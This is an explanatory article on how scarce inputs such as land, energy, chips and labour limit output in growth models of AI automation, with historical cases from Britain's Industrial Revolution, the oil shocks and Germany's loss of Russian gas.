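# Hard and soft bottlenecks in models of AI-driven growth

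## What makes a bottleneck hard or soft

In the economics of growth, a bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits what the whole economy can produce. Economists have long studied such limits for farmland and fuel, and artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the subject. If AI systems take over much of the work that people now do, the supply of effective labour could multiply within a few years, while electricity, chips, land and the remaining human work would grow far more slowly. The growth in total output that a model predicts then depends heavily on how it treats these slow-growing inputs.

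In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether AI could raise the growth of world output to 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. They found no decisive argument against it, but warned against being confident that it would happen, partly because land, energy and physical capital might be slow to expand.

A bottleneck is soft when the economy responds to a shortage by reallocating capital, labour or computing power toward producing the scarce input or doing without it. The shortage then slows growth without capping output. A bottleneck is hard when it leads to absorption, meaning that extra output only bids up the price of an input whose quantity does not rise, and a growing share of income goes to the input's owners.

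### Inputs, output and saving

An input, or factor of production, is anything used in production, such as hours of work, machines, land or energy. A production function is a formula that gives the output from given amounts of inputs. The simplest growth models have two inputs, labour and capital, where capital means the machines, buildings and equipment that people have already produced.

Robert Solow's 1956 paper *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* set out the model on which most later growth models build. In this model, capital and labour determine each year's output through the production function. People save a constant fraction of that output and consume the rest. The savings pay for new machines, which raise the next year's output, and the process repeats. Economists call this capital accumulation. Most versions also subtract depreciation, the part of the capital stock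 that wears out each year.

Capital is a reproducible input, because the economy can turn output into more of it. Labour in Solow's model is not, because the workforce grows at a rate that saving does not affect. Solow also assumed constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles output. He pointed out that this rules out any "scarce nonaugmentable resource like land", but added in a footnote that the theory could still hold in a country where people can clear new arable land at a roughly constant cost.

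In their survey *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) explain why capital accumulation cannot always keep output growing by itself. If machines substitute poorly for workers, each additional machine per worker adds less output than the last, until output per person stops growing.

### How easily one input replaces another

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It dates from John Hicks's *Theory of Wages* of 1932 (de La Grandville and Solow, 2016, *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth*). If machines become 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms will use more machines per worker. If the ratio of machines to workers rises by 0.5%, σ is 0.5; if it rises by 2%, σ is 2. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Left and right shoes, an example from Trammell and Korinek,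 have a σ of zero.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, also determines how each input's factor share, the fraction of total income paid to it, changes as the input becomes more plentiful. If σ is below 1 and machines become 1% more plentiful, their relative price falls by more than 1%, so the owners of machines get a smaller share. If σ is above 1, the price falls by less than 1% and the owners' share grows. Trammell and Korinek illustrate the first case with food. Other goods are poor substitutes for food, and people spent a larger part of their incomes on it when it was much scarcer.

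Most of the models in this field use a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced it to economics in 1961, a collaboration that *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) reconstructs from archives. With two inputs X and Z it reads

Y = [s·X^ρ + (1 − s)·Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Output Y and the inputs X and Z are measured relative to their starting levels, so all three begin at 1, and s is X's initial share of income. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = X^s·Z^(1−s), in which factor shares stay constant as the quantities change. When σ is zero, it becomes the Leontief, or fixed-proportions, function, in which output equals the smaller of X and Z. Solow wrote of this case that "the first bottleneck to be reached limits the rate of output".

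The choice among these forms matters a great deal when inputs grow by large factors. Suppose X stays fixed, each input starts with half of income, and Z is multiplied by 100. Output does not rise at all under fixed proportions, roughly doubles with σ at 0.5, rises tenfold with Cobb-Douglas, and rises about thirtyfold with σ at 2. Recent work on AI often separates thinking from physical production. For example, *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) uses a CES framework with an intelligence sector, where AI can scale quickly, and a physical sector, where it cannot.

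### Three questions about a scarce input

Writers on AI and growth do not agree on what "hard" means. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson uses "hard bottleneck" to mean that the elasticity of substitution between inputs (σ) is below 1, so output has a ceiling if one input stays fixed, in this case the computing power available for AI research. In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek use "hard resource constraint" for cases where an input is in fixed supply and complements everything else.

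Other authors use "hard" for limits set by physics. Magnus Vinding's essay *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* refers to hard physical limits on efficiency. Electric motors, for example, are already about 90% efficient, so they can't become ten times more efficient. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* looks for similar limits in AI software, chip technology and chip production. Both kinds of obstacle appear in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, an older study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Investment can ease two of the constraints it examines, power supply and chip-making capacity. Another is the "latency wall", a limit on speed caused by unavoidable delays within the training computation. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, uses "bottleneck" in a second sense, for work that is essential for unhindered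 growth.

Physical limits are a poor guide to what holds an economy back in a particular decade. A limit far above present use constrains nothing for the time being. An input with no physical limit in sight can hold output down for years if new capacity is slow to build. Three questions are more useful:

- Can other inputs replace the scarce one?
- Can the economy turn output into more of it?
- How long does that take?

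A bottleneck is hard if, over the period studied, other inputs are poor substitutes for the scarce input and spending more on it does not increase its quantity. It is soft if the economy can redirect output to produce more of the input or to replace it. The classification depends on the period, so chips may be a hard bottleneck over one year and a soft one over ten.

Replacement and expansion are separate questions, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat them separately in their model of AI progress, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They first observe that an input can become a bottleneck to the extent that it complements the others. They then add a loop in which better AI raises output and the higher output pays for more computing power, which may relieve the shortage. They apply this loop both to a whole economy and to a single AI company. The distinction matters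 for judging bottlenecks because a company with growing revenue can bid chips away from other buyers without much effect on their price, while the world as a whole can get more chips only if more are made.

### The ceiling when one input is fixed

Return to the CES formula, hold the scarce input X at its starting level of 1, and let Z grow. If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative, and Z^ρ shrinks toward zero as Z increases. The second term in the brackets fades away and only s is left. Output therefore approaches

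s^(1/ρ) = s^(−σ/(1−σ)).

This is the largest factor by which output can rise, where s is the fixed input's initial share of income. If markets are competitive, so that each unit of an input earns what an extra unit would add to output, the fixed input's share at any later point is s divided by the whole expression in the brackets. That share tends to 100% as Z grows.

With equal starting shares and a σ of about 0.71 (ρ = −0.4), the ceiling is 2^2.5, or about 5.7, times the starting level. Forethought uses the same numbers and gives the ceiling as about six times. This σ is close to the 0.7 that Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and Epoch AI applied their estimate to AI research.

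| Other input, multiple of start | Output, multiple of start | Scarce input's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.4 | 72% |
| 100 | 3.9 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 94% |
| Without limit | 5.7 | 100% |

The row for a hundredfold increase illustrates absorption. Output is 3.9 times as high, and the owners of the scarce input receive 86% of it, so each unit of that input earns almost seven times what it did before, although they supply no more of it. The increase is scarcity rent, the part of a price that reflects limited supply rather than the cost of production. The owners of the other input supply 100 times as much as before and earn about 7% more in total.

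The same ceiling appears in current models of automation. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), capital takes over a growing share of tasks. But potential output stays bounded, no matter how much capital accumulates, as long as the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour's tasks and capital's tasks is below 1.

The ceiling's height is much less certain than its existence. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,186 estimates of σ between capital and labour from 121 studies. The estimates average 0.9, but the paper's corrections for publication bias and two choices of method lower the mean to 0.3. With equal starting shares, output can rise at most 512-fold if σ is 0.9, but only 35% if σ is 0.3. Even the narrower range that Erdil and Besiroglu take from another review, 0.45 to 0.87, puts the ceiling on output anywhere from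 below 2 to about 100 times its starting level.

An input's starting share of income also matters. At a σ of 0.71, an input that earns half of all income caps output at 5.7 times its initial level, while one that earns 5% caps it at about 1,800 times, which is too high to matter for most purposes. A small share today is some evidence that an input will not bind soon, though the share rises as the other inputs outgrow it.

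A deeper problem with inferring ceilings from measured values of σ is that the data cover too narrow a range. Forethought notes that the ratio of labour to capital in the underlying data often varies only by a factor of about two, while AI scenarios involve increases of several orders of magnitude. If the other input doubles, output rises by 33% with σ at 0.5, by 38% with σ at 0.71 and by 41% with Cobb-Douglas, and these results are hard to tell apart in noisy data. If the input increases a hundredfold, output is multiplied by 2, 3.9 and 10 respectively. σ also may not stay constant over such a range. Economists use the CES form, which assumes that it does, largely because it is convenient.

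A broad category of work may also look easy to replace as a whole while containing a small task that has no substitute. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* responds to an argument that AI could raise output enormously by multiplying remote work, since remote and on-site tasks appear to replace each other easily. The comment splits these categories into finer ones and concludes that an aggregate σ measured today cannot settle whether a bottleneck exists.

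The formula also assumes that no inputs can move into the scarce part of production, which is true when the scarce input is a fixed area of land but often false when it is a kind of work. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy in which many tasks complement one another and AI automates all but a fraction f of them. Inputs no longer needed for the automated tasks shift to the remaining ones, so each remaining task receives 1/f times as much as before. This raises the ceiling on output by a further factor of 1/f, to f^(−1/(1−σ)). With a tenth of tasks left and σ at 0.5, the ceiling rises from 10 times the starting output to 100 times. This assumes practically unlimited input to the automated tasks, which Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge is generous. If AI supplied only nine times the present input to those tasks, output could rise about tenfold at most, even with every task automated.

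### Fixed proportions without a ceiling

All these ceilings apply only if the scarce input, or the stock of inputs that can move to the scarce tasks, is fixed. If the economy can produce more of the scarce input, even a σ of zero need not cap output.

Suppose that each unit of yearly output needs 2 units of capital and 1 unit of energy, in fixed proportions, so extra machinery can't make up for missing energy. But power stations are capital too. If supplying 1 unit of energy a year takes 1 unit of capital, each unit of yearly output requires 3 units of capital, 2 in factories and 1 in power stations. A capital stock of K therefore produces K/3 a year. If people save 30% of that, which is 10% of K, and 5% of K wears out each year, then capital, energy and output all grow by 5% a year indefinitely.

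This economy grows more slowly when energy takes more capital to produce. If energy needed no capital, growth would be 10% a year. If a unit of energy takes 2 units of capital, output is K/4, saving is 7.5% of K, and growth is 2.5%. At 4 units of capital, saving just replaces worn-out equipment and growth is zero; beyond that, the economy shrinks. So at a given saving rate, an input can be reproducible and still take too much capital to sustain growth.

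If the energy supply is fixed, say because it all comes from dams and every suitable river already has one, output grows until it uses all the energy and then stops. If people still saved 30% of their income, they would keep adding machines until all their savings went to replacing old ones. Two-thirds of the machines would then be idle. Solow found the same redundant capital under fixed proportions. Once machines are idle, an extra one adds nothing to output, and under competition all income goes to the owners of the energy.

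The σ between capital and energy is zero in every version of this example. The versions differ in whether, and under what conditions, the economy can make more energy. A low σ is evidence only about substitutability, which is a different property from reproducibility.

Rebelo (1990), in *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, worked out the general condition for growth to sustain itself without outside technical progress. The economy needs a "core" of capital goods that it can produce with constant returns and without using any fixed factor, directly or indirectly. The factories and power stations in the example form such a core. They would not if power stations required an irreplaceable metal in fixed supply, even though builders could still build one whenever they had the metal.

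Fixed factors limit growth less when they are outside the core. In Rebelo's basic model, capital reproduces itself without land, and only consumer goods need land, in a Cobb-Douglas combination with capital. Consumption then grows at a constant fraction of capital's growth rate. If the exponent on capital is 0.7 and capital grows by 5% a year, consumption grows by 3.5%. More land raises the level of consumption but not its growth rate. This result depends on the Cobb-Douglas form. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and land, σ, were below 1, capital could keep growing while consumption approached a ceiling.

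A fixed factor that enters all production with a σ of exactly 1 is a borderline case. The production function has no ceiling, since enough capital can push output to any level, but saving may not supply enough capital. If the fixed factor receives half of income, capital and output each start at 1 unit, and the saving and depreciation rates stay at 30% and 5%, output settles at 6 units, where all saving goes to replacing worn-out capital. With steady technical progress, output keeps growing, and Trammell and Korinek show that its long-run growth rate equals the rate of technical progress divided by the fixed factor's share of income. If technology improves by 1% a year, a fixed factor with half of income permits growth of 2% a year, and one with 5% of income permits 20%. Such a factor slows growth more when its share is larger, and it fits the definition of a soft bottleneck.

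### How long expansion and replacement take

Lead time is the delay between paying for new capacity and being able to use it. If a power station takes five years to build, the energy supply is nearly fixed for five years after demand jumps, so the ceiling formula describes that period better. The calculation that treats energy as reproducible is more suitable over thirty years.

A permanent lead time slows growth only modestly. In the example where a unit of energy takes 1 unit of capital, suppose that people have to install the energy capital five years before it delivers any energy. A growing economy then always has some capital tied up in unfinished power stations, and its growth rate falls from 5% to about 4.3% a year. A ten-year delay lowers it to about 3.7%. Lead times do most of their harm when demand rises suddenly and nobody has ordered the capacity in advance.

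Replacing one input with another also takes time, so σ tends to be higher over long periods than over short ones. Forethought draws on an explanation the economist Charles Jones proposed in 2003. Existing production methods suit the old mix of inputs, so a large increase in one input is of little use at first. Over the years, people devise methods that suit the new mix, and the complementarity weakens. An estimate of σ based on changes within a year may therefore make a bottleneck look harder than it would be over a decade.

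Models represent these delays differently. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation that lets users change its main assumptions, imposes adjustment costs on both computing equipment and other capital. Rapid expansion is then possible but expensive, so a bottleneck can be relieved faster at a higher cost. Erdil and Besiroglu examined investment delays separately and concluded that they would prevent growth of 30% a year only if investment adjusted much more slowly than the wider economy grew. As evidence of how fast an economy can build, they cited China's catch-up growth, which was sustained at around 10% a year and peaked at around 15%, about half the 30% rate.

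## Farmland in Britain's Industrial Revolution

Before the nineteenth century, land limited English production more than any other input. It supplied food for workers, fodder for horses and oxen, and wood to heat homes and workshops. Landowners could add only a little usable land by draining swamps and clearing forests. During the Industrial Revolution, output nevertheless grew faster than before, and land became less important to production.

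### More people on the same land

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that populations grow when living standards improve. If land is fixed, each additional worker adds less to output than the one before, so wages fall until the population stops growing. Better crops or tools raise incomes for a while, but in the long run the country has more people at the old standard of living. Landowners gain because more people compete for the same fields.

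The simplest version of this economy has the production function Y = A·Z^α·L^(1−α), where Z is the fixed amount of land, L is labour and A is productivity, the output obtained from given inputs. The exponent α measures how much output depends on land. In a competitive market the wage is (1 − α)·A·(Z/L)^α. If α is 0.7, doubling the population lowers the wage by 38% and raises the rent on each acre by 23%.

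English history before 1600 fits this account well. Repeated plagues, including the Black Death of 1348, halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose steeply. The population then recovered and wages fell. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) shows that by 1630 wages and population were both almost exactly where they had been in 1300. *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) plots data for 1450 to 1800 in which land rents also rose and fell with the population.

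However, the population responded slowly. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and that it took more than a century to recover half of the losses from a plague. A country could therefore stay well above its long-run standard of living for generations.

### A technology that needs no land

Hansen and Prescott built a model in which an economy leaves this condition without any sudden change in its people, policies or rate of invention. Firms can produce the same good in two ways. The "Malthus" technology, which stands for the family farm, uses land, labour and capital, and land earns 30% of the income. The "Solow" technology, which stands for the factory, uses only labour and capital. Both are available from the start, and the productivity of each grows at a constant rate.

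At first the factory is too inefficient to be worth running. Its productivity has to exceed a threshold,

(r/θ)^θ · (w/(1 − θ))^(1−θ),

where w is the wage, r is the cost of renting capital and θ is capital's share of income in the factory. This expression is the cost of the labour and capital needed to make one unit of output when factory productivity equals 1. While everyone farms, population growth keeps wages constant, and the return on capital is constant too, so the threshold does not move. Factory productivity keeps rising and must eventually cross it. Labour and capital then begin to move out of farming, and living standards rise because output no longer depends so heavily on land.

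In the simulation, the farm technology's share of labour and capital drops below 1% within three generations of 35 years each. That speed depends on the assumption that early factories improved as fast as industrial economies did after the Second World War. Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020), in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, applied the model to English data and assumed much slower early progress of 10% every 25 years. With that assumption, the landless technology did not employ 95% of capital until 1870 or 95% of labour until 1895. They chose its productivity so that firms would first adopt it in 1745, so the model does not predict the starting date.

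Hansen and Prescott call the transition inevitable, but that result depends on their assumption that factory technology improves for centuries before anyone uses it. In *Directed Technical Change and the British Industrial Revolution*, Pezzey, Stern and Lu (2017) instead let the direction of technical progress depend on economic conditions. One sector of their model uses a fixed quantity of wood, and the other uses coal at a fixed price. They found that an industrial revolution is not inevitable when the two sectors' products can replace each other easily enough. An economy therefore may not develop a substitute for a scarce input even when one is possible.

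### Estimating the role of land

Bouscasse and colleagues estimated how productivity and the role of land changed in England between 1250 and 1870, mainly using the real wages of unskilled building workers and the size of the population. If productivity stays the same, wages fall along a curve as the population grows. Wages higher than the curve predicts for a given population mean that productivity has risen.

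The slope of the curve comes from comparing wages and population in the 1340s and the 1360s, before and after the Black Death. The comparison skips the 1350s because landlords were trying to hold wages down, using a 1351 law that capped them at pre-plague levels. A 1% larger population went with wages about 0.7% lower. The full model adds capital, which tends to grow with the population and partly offsets the pressure on land. Its land exponent α before industrialisation is 0.54.

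From the 1760s the data also cover land rents and the capital stock, so α can vary in the model from then on. If α had stayed constant, rents would have risen in proportion to the national wage bill. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and real wages rose too, yet rents increased only modestly. In the model, this is because α fell, reaching 0.29 by 1860. Together with an estimated rise in labour's exponent from 0.23 to 0.36, this implies that land income fell by about two-thirds relative to wages.

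Their estimates of productivity growth depend heavily on this change:

| Period | Productivity growth per decade |
|---|---|
| 1250–1600 | 0% |
| 1600–1800 | 2% |
| After 1810, with the role of land falling | 5% |
| After 1810, with the role of land held constant | 16% |

The more detailed model thus attributes about two-thirds of the simpler model's apparent productivity growth to the declining importance of land. Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that this division depends partly on definitions. The steam engine was an invention, and a less detailed model would count all its effects as productivity.

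The size of the decline is also uncertain. The estimate rests largely on one index of rents and uses a Cobb-Douglas model, in which σ between land and labour equals 1. *How Substitutable are Fixed Factors in Production?* (Wilde, 2012) used the timing of plagues to estimate σ between land and other inputs in pre-industrial England and found it significantly below 1. With a σ that low and no change in technology, population growth should have raised land's share of income. The modest rise in rents is therefore stronger evidence of technological change than it would be under the Cobb-Douglas model, although imports of food and cotton grown on foreign land would also have held rents down.

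### Coal in place of woodland

In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), the historian E. A. Wrigley attributes the change to coal, which let the economy grow beyond the limits of muscle and wood. Almost all energy had previously come from plants, eaten as food or burned as fuel, so more energy required more land. Coal came from underground, and mine owners could increase the supply by hiring more miners and sinking more shafts.

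Replacing the energy Britain got from coal in 1800 would have taken 15 million acres of woodland, about a quarter of Great Britain's area, according to *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, a book review in Times Higher Education. This figure excludes the labour of tending and cutting the trees. Coal use in England and Wales quadrupled between 1800 and 1850. If it grew at the same rate in the rest of Britain, the woodland needed in 1850 would have covered more than the whole island.

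Wrigley's estimates of energy use in England and Wales, which Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce, show that the replacement was gradual. The amounts are in petajoules per year.

| Source | 1560 | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and draught animals | 36 | 60 | 63 | 76 | 118 |
| Firewood | 22 | 23 | 23 | 19 | 2 |
| Wind and water | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 141 | 409 | 1,689 |
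| Coal's share of the total | 11% | 50% | 61% | 79% | 92% |

Coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, long before steam engines were common. According to the Soft Machines blog post *England’s early energy transition to fossil fuels*, coal overtook firewood early in the seventeenth century, and its use grew mainly because industry needed heat. Steam engines later let coal do mechanical work as well, but the energy supplied by people and animals kept growing until 1850, so coal added far more energy than it displaced.

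This early start makes the productivity estimates less certain. Bouscasse and colleagues had no systematic data on rents and capital before 1760 and assumed that α was constant until then. If coal was already reducing the need for land in the seventeenth century, their model would count that effect as productivity growth, and part of the estimated 2% growth per decade after 1600 might instead be the substitution of coal for land.

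Farmland does badly on two of the three questions about a scarce input. England could not make much more of it, and existing methods could not easily replace it, as Wilde's low σ indicates. New methods did replace much of it, but they took generations to spread. Coal overtook firewood more than a century before the Industrial Revolution, and α took another century to fall by half. Farmland was therefore a hard bottleneck over a decade or a working life, and a soft one over two centuries. An estimate of σ from medieval data would not have helped predict the later change.

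### From land to labour

*Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that steam let the British economy do without its traditional bottleneck, land, and that AI could do the same for labour. In its account, cities and early industry grew from 1600, but land held them back until steam removed the constraint around 1800. The essay relies mainly on Bouscasse and colleagues but goes further than their results in three places.

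First, the essay describes rents as "close to flat" after 1750, but Bouscasse and colleagues report a modest increase. This slight exaggeration doesn't undermine the inference that land became less important.

The essay also dates rapid wage growth from 1750, but in the paper's data, real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 and rose sharply only afterwards. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the stagnation to rapid population growth, which pushed wages down while land was still an important constraint in the first decades of industrialisation.

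The third and most important difference concerns the claim that substitution away from land would have been enough to produce the acceleration, even without other productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity growth explains the high output growth "only partly", but they still estimate that it rose from 2% to 5% per decade. Nor does their model make substitution sufficient for lasting gains in wages. The logarithm of the long-run real wage in the model is

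μ/(αγ) + constant,

where μ is productivity growth and γ measures how strongly population growth responds to income. A smaller α makes any given productivity growth more valuable. In a version of the model that allows for changes in days worked, productivity growth of 6% per decade eventually raises wages to four times the level they would have without productivity growth if α is 0.49, and to 18 times that level if α is 0.22. But when μ is zero, the first term is zero whatever the value of α. Substitution amplified the effect of productivity growth on wages and could not have taken its place.

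The British case is also weak evidence about how fast AI-driven growth could be. In the figures Hansen and Prescott cite, output per hour in the United Kingdom barely changed between 1700 and 1780 and grew by about 1.2% a year between 1820 and 1870. That acceleration was historic, but 1.2% is far below the 30% annual growth in some AI scenarios. AI might spread faster than steam engines did, but the British data provide no evidence about that.

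According to the essay, the comparison with labour holds only under two conditions. AI services, including those that robots perform, would have to become a large majority of the economy, and producing them would have to require very little human labour, counting everything from chip design to power generation. If only the first condition held, the AI sector would still need more workers to grow.

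The essay concedes that labour's share of income had not fallen much by the time it was published in the 2020s, whereas the land exponent in England fell by almost half. Labour has far more varied uses than farmland. Coal could relieve the pressure on land by replacing one of its main products, fuel, while AI would have to replace workers in a wide range of tasks. People might also spend more of their rising incomes on services that still need human workers, such as health care, which would keep labour's share up even if AI did most other work.

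The essay therefore proposes measuring the labour share at each stage of today's AI supply chain and tracking how it changes. A low and falling share would be early evidence that the AI sector can grow without a matching increase in workers, much as slow-growing rents were evidence that England's economy could grow without more land. The author knew of no serious attempt to make this estimate.

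## Scarce fuel, from the oil shocks to Germany's loss of Russian gas

Coal let England produce more than its farmland alone could support, but mining a coal seam, unlike farming a field, leaves less for later. After the price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, economists asked whether an economy running on a finite stock of fuel could last indefinitely. Three papers published in 1974 set out the basic answers: *The Optimal Depletion of Exhaustible Resources* by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, *Intergenerational Equity and Exhaustible Resources* by Robert Solow, and *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources* by Joseph Stiglitz.

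### Living on a finite stock

In these models, capital and a resource such as oil produce output together, and total use of the resource can never exceed the original stock. Annual use therefore has to dwindle, and capital has to replace the resource. Whether it can do so depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between the two.

If σ is above 1, capital can produce some output without any of the resource, so the economy can survive running out.

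If σ is below 1, each unit of the resource can support only a limited amount of output, however much capital the economy adds. If σ is 0.5 and the resource initially earns 5% of income, for example, output per unit of the resource can never exceed 20 times its starting level. If the stock would last 100 years at the initial rate of use, the economy's total future output is less than 2,000 years of output at the initial rate. Without technical progress, consumption must eventually fall toward zero, and it would do so sooner in an automated economy that burned its fuel faster.

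The Cobb-Douglas case, with σ equal to 1, is the borderline case. If the workforce is constant, output is Y = K^α·R^β, where K is capital, R is the amount of the resource used each year, and α and β are their shares of income. Enough capital can make up for any reduction in R that leaves it above zero. Solow showed that, without technical progress, consumption can stay constant forever only if α is greater than β.

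To see why, suppose that people hold output constant and invest a fixed amount each year, so that capital grows from 1 unit to 2, 3, 4 and so on. The resource needed to produce the same output falls in proportion to K^(−α/β). If α equals β, annual resource use falls to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of its initial level. The sum of these fractions grows without limit, so any finite stock runs out. If α is twice β, annual use falls to 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, and total use never exceeds about 1.64 times the first year's use. A finite stock can then last forever if people choose a low enough level of output. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.05, doubling the capital stock cuts the need for the resource by a factor of 64.

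Solow's result requires capital that never wears out. If a fixed fraction of it wears out every year, maintaining an ever-larger stock eventually takes more than the economy's entire output. Stiglitz found that technical progress can still sustain consumption per person if its rate exceeds population growth multiplied by the resource's share of income. With population growth of 1% a year and a resource share of 5%, anything above 0.05% a year is enough.

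People might not choose to sustain consumption even when their economy could. Dasgupta and Heal showed that if people give less weight to welfare further in the future, the best plan by their own standards can let consumption dwindle to nothing.

### Energy saving after 1973

The 1974 models do not determine σ for fuel or how fast technology can reduce the need for it. *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2019) estimated both from American data since 1949. It combined capital and labour into one Cobb-Douglas input and put that input into a CES function with fossil energy (coal, oil and natural gas).

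Energy's share of income rose and fell almost in step with its price, as one would expect if firms can hardly change their energy use within a year and so pay more when the price rises. Two statistical methods gave one-year estimates of σ of 0.054 and 0.005. Känzig and Williamson, in *Unraveling the drivers of energy-saving technical change*, later estimated 0.026 from quarterly data.

With σ that low, energy efficiency is nearly the same as output per unit of energy, which makes it easy to track. Hassler and colleagues found that energy efficiency grew by 0.1% a year between 1949 and 1973, and by 2.54% a year after that. At the later rate, output per unit of energy doubles in about 28 years. A shift from manufacturing to services could explain some of the acceleration, but efficiency growth also accelerated within manufacturing, though slightly less.

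The efficiency of capital and labour grew more slowly during the years when energy efficiency improved fastest. Hassler and colleagues took this as a sign that engineers and researchers had redirected their efforts. In their model, a fixed amount of research can go toward saving energy or toward saving capital and labour, and expensive energy makes research on saving energy more worthwhile. Economists call this directed technical change. A factory needs a nearly fixed amount of fuel to run its existing machines, but over the decades its owners replace them with more efficient ones.

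Hassler and colleagues' estimates imply that, without research directed at saving energy, energy's share of income would climb to 100% in the long run. With that research, the share would settle at about 7%, compared with about 3% in 1949, while consumption would grow by 1.9% a year and fossil fuel use would fall by 1.5% a year.

The 7% comes from how much energy efficiency researchers must give up to make capital and labour more efficient, which is about 13.7% for another 1%. Researchers have no reason to change direction when the gain and the loss are worth the same, which happens when capital and labour together earn 13.7 times as much as energy. Energy's share is then 1/14.7, or 6.8%. The estimate of this trade-off is much less certain than that of σ. When Hassler and colleagues measured the trade-off from slower movements in the data, energy's long-run share came out at about 14%.

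It is also unclear how much of the improvement was a response to scarcity. Känzig and Williamson found that energy price shocks explain only about a third of the variation in energy-saving technology after eight years. Efficiency gains unrelated to prices explain much of the change in the 1990s and early 2000s, when the United States introduced programmes such as Energy Star. High prices did lead to energy saving, but a forecast that assumes they caused all the improvement after 1973 would understate how hard a bottleneck fuel was.

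### Why a small cost share can mislead

Energy-saving technology takes years to develop, so it offers little help when much of the supply disappears at once. Economists often estimate the damage with a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient economy, a small change in one industry's productivity changes total output in proportion to that industry's sales as a share of GDP. If an industry's sales equal 4% of GDP and its productivity falls by 1%, total output falls by 0.04%.

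Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, point out that electricity production and the retailer Walmart each have sales of roughly 4% of American GDP. Hulten's theorem therefore predicts that an equal productivity loss in either would reduce GDP by the same amount. But shoppers can go to another store, while most of the economy stops without electricity.

The theorem holds exactly only for very small changes. When a hard-to-replace input becomes scarce, its price rises so much that its share of spending goes up, and each further loss does more damage than the one before. Baqaee and Farhi's correction amounts to using the average of the shares before and after the shock:

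change in log output ≈ ½ · (share before + share after) · change in log productivity.

Spending on crude oil rose from around 2% of world output to about 8% in the 1970s. Accounting for this rise increases the estimated loss from the oil shocks from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output. The same effect operates more slowly in a growing economy, as industries with little productivity growth take up a larger share of spending. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that this effect reduced total American productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

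The damage from a shock also depends on whether workers and capital can move into the affected industry. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 10 producing energy and 90 producing everything else, and energy initially accounts for 10% of spending. Then the best mines flood, and each energy worker produces half as much. The table shows the fall in total output, assuming that workers who move into energy are as productive as those already there.

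| σ between energy and other goods | Workers cannot move | Workers can move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| 0.2 | 20.5% | 8.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 9.1% |

Hulten's theorem gives a 6.7% fall in output in every case. With fixed proportions and workers who cannot move, halving the energy supply halves output and leaves half of the 90 workers outside energy with nothing useful to do. If those workers can move, about 8 of them go into energy production, and output falls by only 9%. A low σ causes a large loss of output here only when the economy cannot reallocate its workers.

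### Two forecasts for Germany

Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 was an unusually clear test of these ideas. Before Russia invaded Ukraine that February, Germany bought about 55% of its natural gas from Russia. Gas supplied more than a quarter of the country's energy but accounted for only about 1% of national spending. Most of it came by pipeline, and Germany had no terminal of its own for receiving liquefied natural gas (LNG) by ship. Adding workers could not have raised domestic production enough to replace the Russian gas.

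Within two weeks of the invasion, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues estimated in *What if?* that stopping Russian energy imports would lower German GDP by 0.5% to 3% in the short run. They used Baqaee and Farhi's methods in a model of 40 countries and 30 industries, and checked the results against a simple CES function with gas as one input and everything else as the other. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) later used the simple function in *The Power of Substitution* to show how much the loss depends on whether σ is exactly zero. The table gives the losses they calculated for a 20% cut in gas, and adds the same calculation for σ at 0.1 and for a 30% cut.

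| σ between gas and other inputs | Output loss, 20% less gas | Output loss, 30% less gas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Moll and colleagues emphasise the drop from 20% to 2.7%, which shows that even a little substitution greatly reduces the loss when the input has a small share. In the second column, however, cutting gas by 30% instead of 20% quadruples the loss when σ is 0.05. A modest error about σ or the size of the shortage could therefore have turned a mild recession into a depression.

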